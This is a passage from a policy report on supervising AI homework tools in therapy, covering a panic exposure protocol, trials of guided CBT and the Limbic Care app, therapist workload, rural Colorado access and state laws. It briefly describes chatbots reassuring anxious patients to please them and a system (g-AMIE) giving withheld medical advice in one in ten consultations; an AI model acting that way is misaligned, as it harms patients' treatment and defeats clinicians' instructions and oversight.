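2. At home she breathes fast for one minute, waits for the dizziness to fade, and repeats this twice. She doesn't make the exercise longer or harder before the next session.
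3. She does it at six in the evening on Wednesday and Thursday, and never late at night or after a quarrel.
4. Before each round, the software asks what she expects to happen and how sure she is, from 0 to 10. Afterwards it asks what did happen.
5. The software may explain the steps and encourage her to continue. It may not assure her that she is safe, suggest a calming exercise, propose a new task or discuss other problems.
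6. She may stop whenever she wants, and notes why. She must stop and seek medical help if she faints, or if she has chest pain that continues after her breathing returns to normal.
7. If she mentions wanting to die or hurt herself, the software stops the exercise, displays crisis contacts and alerts a named person.
8. If she hasn't started by Friday at noon, the therapist sends her a message. On Tuesday they compare her predictions with what happened.

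The fifth instruction is probably the hardest for a language model to follow. A patient who feels faint is likely to ask whether she is all right, and a model that tends to please its users is likely to say yes. If it reassures her every time, she may conclude that she coped only because the chatbot was there, and remain afraid of being dizzy without it. The calming exercise she did in the same app last Thursday could have a similar effect if she used it to escape the sensation. Software that screens conversations for danger would find nothing wrong, because every reply would be kind and medically harmless.

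The therapist also can't assume that the software will follow its instructions. In the study of g-AMIE, the system was supposed to withhold medical advice but gave it in one in ten consultations. He can test a tool by playing the patient and pleading for reassurance, which would show him how it usually responds but not every reply it might give. It would therefore be sensible to read the conversations from the first two exercises. They are short, he knows what to look for, and he can change the instructions before the patient tries something harder.

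These instructions protect the patient only while she is doing the exercise. If the same app also offers open conversation, she can use it on Friday night to talk about her sister, and the instructions won't apply. A therapist who relies on defining the task should choose a tool that lets him switch off the open chat, or supervise the chat another way. In Colorado he couldn't assign the exercise in this form, because homework is exempt there only if it doesn't treat a disorder.

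### Courses with and without human support

The closest evidence on the timing of human support comes from guided internet therapy courses. Most of these teach cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), in which patients learn to test frightening thoughts and change what they do about them. Researchers have compared guided courses with unguided ones, in which patients work alone.

*CBT treatment delivery formats for panic disorder* (Papola, Ostuzzi and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 74 randomised trials with 6,699 participants. It reports effects as *standardised mean differences*, which divide the difference between two groups' average scores by the spread of the scores. A value of about 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.5 moderate. Compared with usual care, guided courses reduced panic symptoms by 0.42 and individual in-person therapy by 0.43. Unguided courses reduced them by 0.21, but the range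 of plausible values included no effect.

This supports asynchronous supervision, because all but one of the guided trials used asynchronous guidance. The evidence is not very secure, though, because more than half of the trials had a high risk of bias and the difference between guided and unguided courses was not itself statistically significant. The one trial with live guidance, described in *Internet-based treatment for Romanian adults with panic disorder* (Ciuca, Berger and colleagues, 2016), was designed to compare live video guidance with no guidance, so it can show whether having a therapist helps but not whether the therapist needs to be live.

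Direct comparisons in other conditions also favour guidance by a small margin. *Self‐Guided Psychological Interventions for the Treatment and Prevention of Eating Disorders* combined ten trials and found an advantage of 0.26 for guided courses. Unguided courses still have some benefit, which *Exploring the Role of Persuasive Design in Unguided Internet-Delivered Cognitive Behavioral Therapy* estimates at 0.31 for depression and 0.45 for anxiety. The depression figure falls to 0.22 when corrected for weak studies and for others that were probably never published. The advantage of guidance may also fade. *Self-directed Technology-Based Therapeutic Methods for Adult Patients Receiving Mental Health Services* describes a trial in which guided patients were less depressed than unguided ones at four months but not at twelve.

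Human support has a larger effect on whether people finish. *Behind the Scenes of Online Therapeutic Feedback in Blended Therapy for Depression* cites a review in which 72% of patients completed courses with a therapist's support, 65% with support from administrative staff, and 26% with no support. These rates come from different trials, so the patients may have differed too. But if staff with no therapeutic role do almost as well as therapists, much of the benefit may come from patients knowing that someone will notice if they stop.

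Guidance doesn't guarantee that patients will do the work. *An Internet-Based Guided Self-Help Intervention for Panic Symptoms* reports a trial of an email-guided course for mild panic symptoms. Only 27% of the people assigned to the course completed at least four of its six lessons. In the analysis of all participants, panic symptoms fell no more in the course group than in the waiting-list group.

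### Faster, more frequent and live support

Several trials kept the course the same and varied the support, including three that Hadjistavropoulos and her co-workers ran in routine care in Canada. *Randomized controlled trial of internet-delivered cognitive behaviour therapy* (Hadjistavropoulos, Schneider and colleagues, 2017) compared weekly messages with support that patients had to request. *A pragmatic factorial randomized controlled trial of transdiagnostic internet-delivered cognitive behavioural therapy* (Hadjistavropoulos, Peynenburg and colleagues, 2020) compared support once and twice a week. *Transdiagnostic Internet-delivered cognitive behaviour therapy with therapist support* (Hadjistavropoulos, Peynenburg and colleagues, 2020) tested whether patients benefit when therapists answer every email within one business day as well as writing once a week.

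*Scheduled telephone support in internet-delivered cognitive behavioral therapy for depression* (Pihlaja, Lipsanen and colleagues, 2026) tested live contact in Finland. All patients received written support, and half also received a weekly 15-minute phone call from a therapist.

| Support compared | Patients | Engagement | Symptoms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly or on request | 180 | 82.4% finished with weekly support, 56.6% on request | Similar improvement |
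| Once or twice a week | 632 | Patients sent more emails with twice-weekly support | No significant difference |
| Weekly, with or without replies in one business day | 675 | No improvement with faster replies | No improvement with faster replies |
| Written, with or without weekly calls | 101 | 73% finished with calls, 40% without | No significant difference |

The trial of reply speed is the most informative about timing. Therapists who answered within a day averaged 13 emails and 155 minutes per patient, instead of 9 emails and 109 minutes. Therapists in earlier research had suggested that quicker replies would help, but those who tried them decided that the difficulties outweighed the benefits. Hadjistavropoulos and colleagues calculate that their sample was large enough to detect a difference of about a quarter of the usual improvement, so a large benefit is unlikely.

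After a year, depression scores had fallen by 51% among patients who received fast replies from therapists at a specialised online clinic, by 55% among patients at the same clinic who received only weekly messages, and by 44% among patients whose therapists worked in community clinics and wrote weekly. The type of clinic, or chance, explains the fast-reply group's advantage over the community-clinic group better than the speed of the replies does.

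*Examining the Utility of a Sleep Resource* describes how therapists offering on-request support still checked weekly symptom questionnaires and contacted patients whose answers raised safety concerns. But the lower completion rate led Hadjistavropoulos and colleagues to warn that safety needs monitoring under this arrangement, since therapists have nothing to check when a patient stops filling in questionnaires.

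Most patients prefer regular contact when they can choose. In Hadjistavropoulos, Schneider and colleagues' *Preference trial of internet-delivered cognitive behaviour therapy* (2019), 78% of 401 patients chose weekly support over support on request. Those who chose support on request started with milder anxiety, and both groups improved by similar amounts. A therapist could reasonably let a patient with mild symptoms decide how often to check in.

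Live calls may be more useful than the table suggests. In the trial of 101 people, depression scores fell by 6.7 points with calls and 5.0 without, a difference that could be due to chance. An earlier trial by the same team included 100 patients who had waited at least two weeks to start and were more likely to drop out. Their scores fell by 3.6 points with calls and 1.1 without, a difference that was just statistically significant. Pihlaja and colleagues conclude that written support is enough for most patients and that services should reserve calls for those at risk of dropping out. This is a sensible use of scarce time, but the two trials don't clearly show that calls help those patients more than others. When the researchers combined the trials, patients who received calls improved more overall.

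The trial also can't separate the effect of live contact from the effect of more contact, because the calls provided both. And a scheduled phone call is a check-in, so the therapist doesn't have to be present while the patient works through a lesson. Colorado would require the therapist to be present if an AI system were delivering the treatment.

### What fixed courses cannot show about language models

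In the reply-speed trial, every patient received the same five lessons over eight weeks, so a therapist could read the whole course before the first patient started. The therapists sent messages to encourage patients, answer questions and deal with risk. A therapist who supervises a language model must also catch faulty replies. A six-day wait for an answer about a lesson is a mild inconvenience, but a patient may already have acted on a harmful reply by the time a therapist corrects it six days later.

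The trials also left out many patients for whom a delay would be most dangerous. Hadjistavropoulos and colleagues excluded people at high risk of suicide, those who had attempted suicide or been hospitalized for their mental health in the previous year, and those whose main problem was psychosis, mania, alcohol or drugs. Staff telephoned every applicant before admission, so the finding that weekly messages work as well as faster ones applies to people who have already been screened. The researchers did ask about unwanted effects of treatment, but 675 patients would be too few to compare rates of suicide attempts, particularly after these exclusions.

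The trial also excluded people who were already receiving psychological treatment for anxiety or depression more than twice a month. The weekly message was participants' main contact with a therapist. A patient who sees her therapist every week already has someone who will notice if she stops practising, so an extra message between sessions might add less.

The way these clinics ran their check-ins is easier to borrow than their results. Therapists spent about 15 minutes a week on each patient's message. They asked whether the patient had understood the lesson, commented on her symptom scores, answered questions, praised practice and dealt with any risk. *Understanding Client Difficulties in Transdiagnostic Internet-Delivered Cognitive Behaviour Therapy* lists what prompted a phone call in the trial of twice-weekly support:

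- a rise of five points or more in symptom scores
- suicidal thoughts
- a week without logging in
- a request from the patient

A therapist could use the same rules with an AI tool without reading any conversations, but he would still need to look at the scores often enough for the rules to be useful. He should also ask the patient what responses she got from the tool and whether any of them surprised her.

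### An AI homework tool in NHS group therapy

*Generative AI–Enabled Therapy Support Tool for Improved Clinical Outcomes and Patient Engagement* (Habicht, Dina and colleagues, 2025) studied clinician-directed homework with a language model in ordinary care. Limbic Care, an app that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 at the time, took patients through CBT exercises in conversation. Clinicians in five services of Britain's National Health Service (NHS) offered it to everyone in 11 therapy groups that met online. Of the 244 patients, 150 used the app and 94 used ordinary worksheets. App users and worksheet users attended the same sessions.

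The app users' dropout rate was 23 percentage points lower, and they missed a smaller share of their sessions. Their recovery rate was 25 points higher, where recovery means starting treatment with symptoms above the clinical threshold and finishing below it. The two groups had similar levels of anxiety and depression at the start, and the researchers adjusted for the small remaining differences as well as for sex and sexual orientation.

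But the patients chose whether to use the app, and those who did may have been more motivated than those who didn't. Clinicians offered the app in the first session, so someone who lost interest straight afterwards might never have installed it, and would then count as a worksheet user who dropped out. Habicht and colleagues acknowledge that a randomised trial should follow.

They also found that patients who completed more exercises in the app attended more sessions and were more likely to recover. This is weaker support than it seems, because a patient who leaves in week two cannot complete the exercises for week five. The correlation with recovery was also slight, at 0.18, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Use of the app fell from 79% of its users in the first week to 51% in the third and 19% in the sixth. Perhaps a few weeks of practice were enough, or the people who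 chose the app would have done well anyway.

Clinicians oversaw the app's use mainly by choosing the exercises. Software monitored the conversations for risk and unsuitable replies, and Limbic's research team monitored both the conversations and the software. The paper says that patients use the app under a trained clinician's supervision, but it doesn't describe clinicians reading the chats or reviewing them with patients. The study therefore provides evidence about assigning a task, but little about the review that should follow. Most of the researchers work for Limbic, so they have an interest in the result. Everyturn Mental Health, which provides the NHS services, also took part.

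*Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI* (McFadyen, Habicht and colleagues, 2026) reports less favourable results from a randomised trial of the same app. The trial gave 540 American adults with symptoms of anxiety or depression either Limbic Care or a digital workbook with the same CBT curriculum. Over six weeks, the app group opened their material 2.4 times as often and spent 3.8 times as long on it, but anxiety and depression fell by similar amounts in both groups. The groups did not differ in adverse events.

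These researchers also had ties to Limbic, but to their credit, they reported plainly that the app did not relieve symptoms better than a workbook. People who chose the app's guided sessions had a larger drop in anxiety, but this comparison has the same self-selection problem as the NHS study. The trial excluded anyone who was in therapy or reported being at risk of self-harm. Neither this trial nor the Therabot trial can show what would happen if a therapist assigned the exercises and discussed them afterwards. To find out, researchers could randomly assign patients in therapy to do the same homework with an AI tool or on paper, and vary whether the therapist reviews the conversations.

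### Whether more homework makes patients better

Arguments for AI homework tools often start from the finding that patients who do more homework improve more. Habicht and colleagues cite meta-analyses in which both the amount and the quality of homework predicted how well CBT worked. This association has at least three possible explanations. Practice may help people recover, people who are already recovering may find it easier to practise, or something else, such as motivation or a calmer home life, may help with both.

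Trials that change how much patients do can help separate these explanations, and the results of several are discouraging. Limbic's app greatly increased the time people spent on CBT material without relieving their symptoms more. Weekly messages raised completion by 26 percentage points in the Canadian trial, yet patients with support on request improved about as much. Pihlaja's phone calls raised completion by 33 points, but their effect on depression was uncertain. If doing more of the work reliably caused improvement, these differences should have led to clearer benefits.

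Homework may still help. All the patients in these trials had exercises to do, so the trials compared more work with less, and the first few exercises may be the most valuable. Some patients may also have stopped because they felt better. Time in an app is also a poor measure of practice, because a patient with panic disorder might learn more from one minute of deliberately induced dizziness than from an hour of pleasant conversation about anxiety.

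How a therapist follows up on homework may also matter, although the evidence is mixed. *Implementing Internet-Delivered Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Depression and Anxiety in Adults* cites research in which patients did worse when therapists were lenient about unfinished work. Leniency may be harmful, or therapists may be more lenient with patients who are struggling. In the trial of twice-weekly support, Hadjistavropoulos and colleagues also randomly assigned some patients to reflect on their homework in questionnaires. These patients logged in less often than the others, and their symptoms improved no more.

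A therapist reviewing the panic exercise should therefore pay more attention to what the patient learned than to how long she spent with the software. If she predicted that she would faint and she didn't, he can ask what she now expects to happen the next time she feels dizzy in a supermarket. If she completed every round but says she managed only because the chatbot kept her calm, he should probably have her repeat the exercise without the chatbot, even though the log will show perfect compliance.

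## Clinician time, continuity of care and rural access

A therapist who sees 25 patients for 50 minutes each spends almost 21 hours a week in sessions. If each patient also used an AI tool for 90 minutes between appointments, and the therapist had to take part every time, that would add 37.5 hours. The therapist would then work about 58 hours a week, not counting time spent writing notes.

### The hours each form of oversight takes

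The caseload and the 90 minutes are assumptions, and so are most of the other inputs in this calculation:

- **Prior approval:** Therabot's participants sent about 260 messages in about six hours, which is 65 in 90 minutes. The therapist spends half a minute approving each reply.
- **Reading the whole log:** a message and its reply average 80 words together, and he reads 240 words a minute.
- **Check-ins:** each takes 15 minutes, as in the Canadian clinics.
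- **Homework:** he spends five minutes of each session setting and reviewing the task.
- **Alerts:** conversations trigger them as often as they did in Sona's July study, or about twice a month for 25 patients, and each takes half an hour.

| Form of oversight | Minutes per patient per week | Hours per week at 90 minutes of use | Hours per week at 45 minutes of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live participation | 90 | 37.5 | 18.8 |
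| Prior approval of every reply | 33 | 13.5 | 6.8 |
| Reading the whole log | 22 | 9.0 | 4.5 |
| Weekly check-in | 15 | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| Ten minutes of log review | 10 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| Homework, within the session | 5 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| Answering alerts | Under 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The last column is probably closer to real use, since six hours over the Therabot trial's eight weeks comes to 45 minutes a week. Brief log review also looks better at that level of use, because a therapist can read almost all of a 45-minute log in ten minutes. With a 90-minute log, the therapist would get through less than half in that time and would more often than not miss a single harmful exchange.

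Use may fall further. Only 19% of Limbic Care's users in the NHS study were still active in the sixth week. If five of the 25 patients kept using a tool for 90 minutes each, live participation would take 7.5 hours and a brief review of the logs would take 50 minutes. Live participation would also take 7.5 hours if all 25 kept using the tool and the therapist joined five conversations at a time, but he would probably notice less in each.

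Few therapists will add 37.5 hours to their week. A therapist with five spare hours could give each patient 12 minutes of live use, or give three patients the full 90 minutes and the other 22 nothing. The main drawback of a presence rule is therefore that patients would use the tool less. Log review would add hours to the therapist's week, probably unpaid unless an insurer or Medicare covered them.

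Alerts take little time to answer, but someone has to be available. If a therapist works 40 hours a week, the other 128 hours need cover, more than three full-time jobs. Thirty therapists sharing that cover would each pay for 4.3 hours a week, about as much time as brief log review takes. A hundred therapists would each pay for 1.3 hours, and their 2,500 patients would trigger about 6.4 alerts a day. A large company can afford this cover, but a therapist in solo practice would find it difficult. If alerts were ten times as common, the team covering the hundred therapists would have 64 a day to answer and might need a second person.

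### Whether AI tools improve continuity

*Continuity of care* means that a patient keeps seeing a clinician who knows her, the clinician learns what has happened since they last met, and the treatment doesn't end too early. Missed appointments, dropout, long waits and loss of contact after discharge are signs of poor continuity.

The most relevant evidence on attendance comes from Habicht and colleagues' NHS study of Limbic Care. The share of sessions missed was 15 percentage points lower among app users than among worksheet users, with a plausible range of 8 to 21 points. App users also attended between one and two more appointments each. But patients chose whether to use the app, so differences in motivation could explain both results.

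In the same study, attendance had no clear relationship with how often patients opened the app or how long they spent in it. If the app itself brought people back to therapy, those who used it most should probably have attended more. Patients who did more exercises relative to how much they read did miss fewer sessions, but they may have been more motivated. The randomised trial by McFadyen and colleagues avoided self-selection, but its participants had no therapist, so it could not measure attendance at therapy. Neither study shows that an AI tool improves attendance or reduces dropout.

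If the 15-point difference were entirely due to the app, a therapist with 25 booked sessions would see almost four more patients a week in hours that would otherwise go empty. Brief log review takes as long as five sessions, so better attendance would make up for most of that time.

It is harder to show that supervised AI tools would reduce waiting times. The National Center for Health Workforce Analysis' *State of the Behavioral Health Workforce, 2025* (2025) cites an average wait of 48 days for behavioural health services in the United States and a survey in which six in ten psychologists were not taking new patients. People on a waiting list usually have no therapist yet, so nobody can supervise a between-session tool for them. Supervising tools for current patients could also make the wait longer. Twenty-five sessions and 25 brief log reviews take 25 hours, in which a therapist without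 AI tools could see 30 patients. To treat as many people in a year, a therapist who reviews logs would need the tool to shorten the average treatment by a sixth, for example from 12 weeks to 10. The NHS study provides no evidence of shorter treatment, since app users attended more sessions.

Habicht and colleagues followed patients only until therapy ended, usually after eight to ten weeks, so their study can't show what an AI tool does after discharge. A tool could plausibly help former patients keep practising or notice that their symptoms are returning. But the therapist has no more sessions in which to discuss the logs, and former patients add to his workload. If treatment lasts 12 weeks and he supervises each patient's tool for eight weeks afterwards, he has about 17 more logs to review each week, which takes 2.8 hours. Live participation for the same people would take 25 hours a week.

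### Where the therapists are

The federal Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA) designates areas that are short of mental health professionals. On 2 December 2025, 137 million people, or 40% of the US population, lived in one, according to HRSA's National Center for Health Workforce Analysis. HRSA's state figures, republished in *Mental Health Care Health Professional Shortage Areas (HPSAs)* by the health policy organisation KFF, show that Colorado's shortage areas had 4.05 million residents at the end of 2025, about two thirds of the state's population. Clinicians met 41% of the need in those areas, compared with 27% nationally.

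These figures are a poor measure of rural access to therapy. The Colorado Rural Health Center (2026) counts 809,253 rural residents in the state, so at least four in five people in Colorado's shortage areas must live in urban counties. The designation is also based on the supply of psychiatrists, who mostly prescribe medication, while psychologists, social workers and counsellors provide most therapy. According to Becker's Behavioral Health, an area generally qualifies if it has at least 30,000 people per psychiatrist, or 20,000 where need is unusually high. HRSA has since published figures for July 2026, but they may include areas that no longer qualify, because HRSA postponed withdrawing some designations to give states more time to review them.

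Counts of therapists are more useful. The University of Washington's *Colorado Rural Behavioral Health Workforce* (2025) used a national registry of clinicians to compare rural and urban counties:

| Clinicians per 100,000 people | Rural Colorado | Urban Colorado | Rural United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychologists | 15.1 | 53.9 | 15.9 |
| Social workers | 90.2 | 136.6 | 68.6 |
| Counsellors | 143.7 | 229.7 | 90.9 |
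| Total | 249.0 | 420.2 | 175.4 |

Rural Colorado has about 40% fewer of these clinicians per person than urban Colorado, but over 40% more than rural America as a whole. The numbers vary widely between counties, and Baca, Cheyenne, Crowley, Dolores and Mineral have no clinicians in any of the three professions. A registry doesn't record how many hours clinicians work or where their patients live, and a counsellor in Denver can treat someone in Baca County by video.

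Young people in rural areas are worse off. Nearly two thirds of rural US counties had no behavioural health clinician for young people in 2025, according to the Rural Health Research Gateway's *The Distribution of the Youth Behavioral Health Workforce* (2026).

The Colorado Health Institute's *Mental Health in Colorado* (2026) reports that access to mental health care in the state improved in 2025. But HRSA's workforce centre projects that by 2038 the national supply will meet only 48% of demand for psychologists and 55% of demand for mental health counsellors. If the projection is right, the clinician hours that a presence rule requires will become harder to find.

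### Whether a presence rule harms rural patients most

ATA Action told Colorado's senators that the real-time rule would harm continuity of care in rural communities, but its letter cites no evidence. The argument for this claim is that fewer therapists have fewer hours in which to be present. Suppose that every therapist in the registry can spare five hours a week for supervision, and that patients use their tools for 90 minutes:

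| Per 100,000 people | Rural Colorado | Urban Colorado |
|---|---|---|
| Patients whom therapists could supervise live | 830 | 1,400 |
| Patients whose logs they could review for ten minutes | 7,470 | 12,600 |

If 2,000 of every 100,000 people in both urban and rural areas wanted a supervised tool, therapists could review everyone's logs. If a rule required therapists to be present while patients used the tool, they could serve 70% of the urban patients but only 42% of the rural ones, so ATA Action is right on these assumptions.

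But the calculation treats demand as independent of the number of therapists, although patients need a therapist to get a supervised tool. Where there are fewer therapists, fewer people are in therapy. If rural and urban therapists each have 25 patients, live participation takes 37.5 hours of each therapist's time, and a rural patient loses as much as an urban one. A person in Baca County who has no therapist loses nothing directly, because nobody could have assigned her a tool under either rule.

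The claim therefore depends on whether rural patients who do have a therapist rely more on the time between sessions. They might, if travel limits them to monthly sessions instead of weekly ones. The Colorado Department of Health Care Policy and Financing's *Rural Health Transformation Program Project Narrative* describes people driving for hours over mountain roads that bad weather often blocks. It also reports that only 6% of older adults in rural areas can get a ride through a ride-hailing service, compared with 36% in urban areas.

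Video therapy removes much of the difficulty of distance. Telehealth made up less than 1% of outpatient behavioural health visits before the Covid-19 pandemic and 40% between March and August 2020, and the National Center for Health Workforce Analysis says its use has remained strong. In one rural region of Colorado, the Colorado Rural Health Center (2024) counted 610 telehealth visits per 1,000 residents. Of these, 32% were for behavioural health, or about one visit for every five residents. A therapist can also join a patient's AI conversation by video, so distance alone doesn't prevent compliance with a rule that requires the therapist to be present.

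Broadband is less reliable in many rural areas, which might limit live oversight. A video call needs a much better connection than typed messages do, so a patient may be able to use an AI tool at home but not have her therapist join by video. Colorado's rule seems to let him join by text, however. A poor connection can also delay an alert or cut off the conversation that should have triggered it. The state's plan aims to halve the share of rural residents without access to telehealth services by 2031. Barriers to telemedicine were also a particular problem for Hispanic or Latino residents and for disabled people (Colorado Health Institute, 2026).

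Emergencies are a better argument for live oversight in rural areas. Colorado's rural suicide rate was 56% higher than its urban rate in 2024, and every rural county has places more than 25 minutes from the nearest ambulance station, according to the Department of Health Care Policy and Financing. Some counties rely on volunteers for over 70% of their emergency crews, and volunteers may be hardest to find on nights and weekends. If the patient who quarrelled with her sister lived in such a county, an alert at eleven on Friday night might reach someone quickly, but an ambulance might still not reach her in time.

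A therapist who was already in the conversation could keep talking to the patient while help was on its way, but if he is unavailable on Friday night, a presence rule only ensures that the tool is off. An on-call clinician could also talk to her by phone, if she answered. A therapist who relies on alerts should arrange more in advance for a rural patient, such as a neighbour who has agreed to go to her house.

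Another objection is that places without therapists could be left with software as an inferior service. If a clinic can show that everyone in a county has an AI tool and someone to read the logs, it may feel less pressure to recruit a counsellor. Colorado's rural health plan proposes $255.5 million for technology and $178.5 million for the workforce over five years, so the two kinds of spending compete for the same budget. These figures are not evidence that software is replacing therapists, because the technology money is for things like telehealth equipment, shared health records and cybersecurity training.

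A presence rule guards against this substitution only within therapy. It keeps a clinic from replacing sessions with a treatment chatbot and a monthly log review, but it doesn't add therapists in counties that have none. A state could address the substitution more directly by requiring a minimum number of sessions with a human therapist for any patient who uses a supervised tool.

### How many people use general chatbots

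KFF (2026) polled 1,343 US adults in February and March 2026 and found that 16% had used AI for information or advice about their mental health in the past year. The share was higher among adults under 30 (28%) and among uninsured people (30%, compared with 14% of insured people). Much of this use was not like therapy, since 11% of all adults had looked up symptoms or general information and only 9% had talked through personal concerns with an AI as they might with a companion.

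Use of AI is growing quickly, at least for health questions in general. A second poll by KFF (2026), published in June, found that 29% of adults used AI for health information at least monthly, up from about 17% two years earlier.

A survey in *JAMA Pediatrics* found that 19.2% of Americans aged 12 to 21, about 8.2 million people, had used chatbots for mental health advice in 2025. KPRC Click2Houston's *Nearly 1 in 5 US teens and young adults* (2026) reports that nearly two thirds of them had told nobody. Hao Yu, who led the survey, said in Digital Health Insights' *Mental healthcare is becoming the proving ground for AI regulation* (2026) that most had not told a parent or a physician.

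It is less clear how many adults tell a clinician. In KFF's first poll, 42% of those who had used AI for their mental health followed up with a mental health professional. But some of them may not have mentioned the chatbot, and the margin of error is 8 points because only 234 people in the poll had used AI this way. A larger survey by West Health (2026) and Gallup found that one in four adults had used AI for physical or mental health information. More than half of those users said they used it to supplement their care before or after seeing a doctor. None of these figures measures how many therapy patients use a chatbot without their therapist's knowledge.

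### Whether patients would switch

Ramotar and colleagues argue that people in therapy already use general chatbots between sessions, so therapists do better to offer them a supervised tool. The argument is reasonable, though it comes from a company that sells such a tool. It implies that a presence rule could make patients less safe by taking away the supervised tool while leaving the general chatbot available.

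For this to happen, patients who lose a supervised tool must turn to a general chatbot they would not otherwise have used, and it must serve them worse. The surveys show that many people find general chatbots convenient. In KFF's first poll, 65% of those who had used AI for any health question said that wanting quick information or support was a major reason. The surveys don't measure whether restricting supervised tools increases this use, and Ramotar and colleagues don't report whether clients who use Grow Therapy's coach use other chatbots less.

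Much of the existing use has other causes. About one in five AI users surveyed by KFF gave the cost of seeing a provider as a major reason, and nearly as many said they had no regular provider or couldn't get an appointment. HealthDay's *One in Four Use AI for Health Information* (2026) reports that 27% of recent users in the West Health survey did not want to pay for a doctor's visit and 14% could not pay for one. Many of these people have no therapist, so a rule about supervised tools wouldn't affect them.

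Some patients who lose access to a tool would return to a worksheet, call a friend or go to sleep. Others may use a general chatbot alongside a supervised tool, because the supervised tool blocks certain topics or because they don't want their therapist to read about them. A supervised tool could also increase the use of general chatbots by making it seem normal to confide in software.

A presence rule could do more harm than good if too many patients switched from a supervised tool to a general chatbot. Suppose that the tool causes harm at a rate *h* per hour and the chatbot at a higher rate *g*, and that patients who switch spend as long on the chatbot as they would have spent on the tool. If a share *s* of patients switch, the rule replaces an hourly harm rate of *h* with an average rate of *s* × *g*. It reduces harm only if *s* is smaller than *h*/*g*.

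The tests of Ash give a rough idea of this threshold. Ash produced potentially harmful content in 6.2% of replies, and the general models did so in 18% to 52%. If harm to patients followed the same pattern, the rule would stop reducing harm once 34% of patients switched to the best of those models, or 12% to the worst. These thresholds are only illustrative. They would be lower if they counted the benefits that patients lose along with the tool, or any harm that a therapist prevents by reading its logs.

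Researchers could measure switching by asking therapy patients in Colorado and in a state that allows log review which AI tools they use and whether their therapist knows. Colorado's law had been in force for only eight weeks in early October 2026, so its effect on patients' habits may take a while to appear. In the meantime, therapists can ask their patients about chatbots, as Candido does. At one minute per session, asking all 25 patients would take 25 minutes a week and would include those who have never had a supervised tool.

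## Laws, device regulation and payment rules that set the timing of oversight

Colorado's law requires the therapist to act during the patient's conversation with the software. Few other states specify when a therapist must act. Some forbid these conversations even when a therapist is present. Others require a professional to approve or oversee them but set no deadline, and a few regulate only what a chatbot discloses or claims to be.

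Published lists of these laws don't reliably show what therapists may do. *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (Becker's Behavioral Health, 2026) reports that Colorado prohibits AI therapy chatbots, whereas *AI in Psychotherapy* (National Law Review, 2026) notes that companies may still offer them there. *Rhode Island*, a summary by the law firm Orrick, describes a flat ban on therapeutic communication by AI and a ban on detecting emotions, but the text of the Rhode Island bill contains neither.

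### Illinois, Nevada and Maine: no AI therapy, even with a therapist present

Illinois has the clearest ban. The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, in force since 1 August 2025, prohibits licensed professionals from allowing AI to "directly interact with clients in any form of therapeutic communication". The act gives nearly the same five examples of therapeutic communication as Colorado's, but it makes no exception for a therapist who takes part. A therapist who joined a patient and a treatment chatbot on video would therefore break the law in Illinois but not in Colorado.

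The act allows later oversight of other work. AI may draft treatment plans if the professional reviews and approves them, and may analyse anonymised data on clients' progress, subject to a professional's review. Neither provision sets a deadline for the review, though the professional presumably has to approve a plan before the patient follows it, as in Colorado.

Illinois also forbids professionals from letting AI "detect emotions or mental states", a ban that Colorado's legislators considered and dropped. On a plain reading, this stops a therapist from using software to search a patient's messages for suicidal thoughts, even messages written to a human clinician. Cerebral's crisis alerts relied on this kind of search. The ban may remove a safeguard from ordinary therapy as well as from AI tools.

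The act gives little guidance to psychiatrists who want to assign an AI tool. Its definition of "licensed professional" covers psychologists, social workers, counsellors and psychiatric nurses, but its catch-all clause excludes physicians. The limits on what licensed professionals may do with AI therefore don't seem to bind psychiatrists. But another provision lets only licensed professionals conduct therapy offered to the public. Read literally, it would stop psychiatrists from offering psychotherapy at all, which legislators almost certainly did not intend.

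Illinois exempts publicly available self-help materials that don't purport to offer therapy. A patient can probably keep using a mood tracker to rate her anxiety, but it is less certain that a chatbot that answers her at length counts as "self-help materials". If it does, Illinois, like Colorado, doesn't require supervision of its use between sessions. The state can impose fines of up to $10,000 per violation, depending on the harm and the circumstances.

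Nevada's AB 406 took effect a month before the Illinois act. According to the California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (2026), which compares several states' laws, it prohibits mental health providers from using AI to provide care to a patient. It also goes further than the Illinois act in regulating companies, which may not program an AI system to provide services within a mental health professional's scope of practice. Therapists in Nevada therefore have no AI conversations to supervise, live or later. Providers may still use AI for administrative tasks such as scheduling, billing and organising notes, but must independently check the accuracy of anything it compiles.

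Maine's governor signed LD 2082 on 13 April 2026, according to the Maine Legislature's *An Act to Regulate the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Under the law, as summarised in Orrick's *Maine*, professionals may not let AI interact with clients in any form of therapeutic communication, and they must review and approve AI-generated recommendations and treatment plans. Orrick gives the law's effective date as 14 July, while Becker's gives 29 July.

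A draft of the Maine bill was more ambiguous. One sentence would have let licensees provide psychotherapy "through the use" of AI if they kept to their scope of practice, the bill's restrictions and professional standards. In February, the deputy commissioner of the department that oversees Maine's licensing boards conveyed the medical licensing board's warning that this wording could cause "confusion and enforcement issues" (Lunner, 2026, *Testimony of Kristina Lunner*). The medical board recommended limiting AI to administrative and supplementary support, and the law that Orrick describes does so.

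### Vermont and Rhode Island: oversight with no deadline

The Vermont General Assembly's *An act relating to regulating the use of artificial intelligence* (2026) took effect when the governor signed it on 17 June. It allows professionals to use AI tools that comply with HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, provided that the professional "reviews and approves any mental health services". The act does not specify when the review must happen.

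A strict reading could require a therapist to approve every reply before the patient sees it, which would make live conversation impossible. A more generous reading could let the therapist approve the service as a whole by testing the tool, deciding that it suits the patient and setting the task. Approval might also mean reading the log afterwards, although people don't usually "approve" something that has already happened.

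The definitions give some support to approving the service as a whole. Mental health services are provided "through therapeutic communications and therapeutic decisions", and a therapeutic decision is the final determination about a diagnosis or about choosing, changing or ending treatment. If a service requires both, a single chatbot reply isn't a service, so the therapist needn't approve each one. The act's stated purpose is also to prevent AI systems from delivering care "independently". Lynn Currier, who directs the state's association of social workers, says in VTDigger's *What's AI's place in mental health care* (2026) that the main intent was to prohibit "independent AI therapy bots". A tool that a therapist has chosen and checks regularly is arguably not independent.

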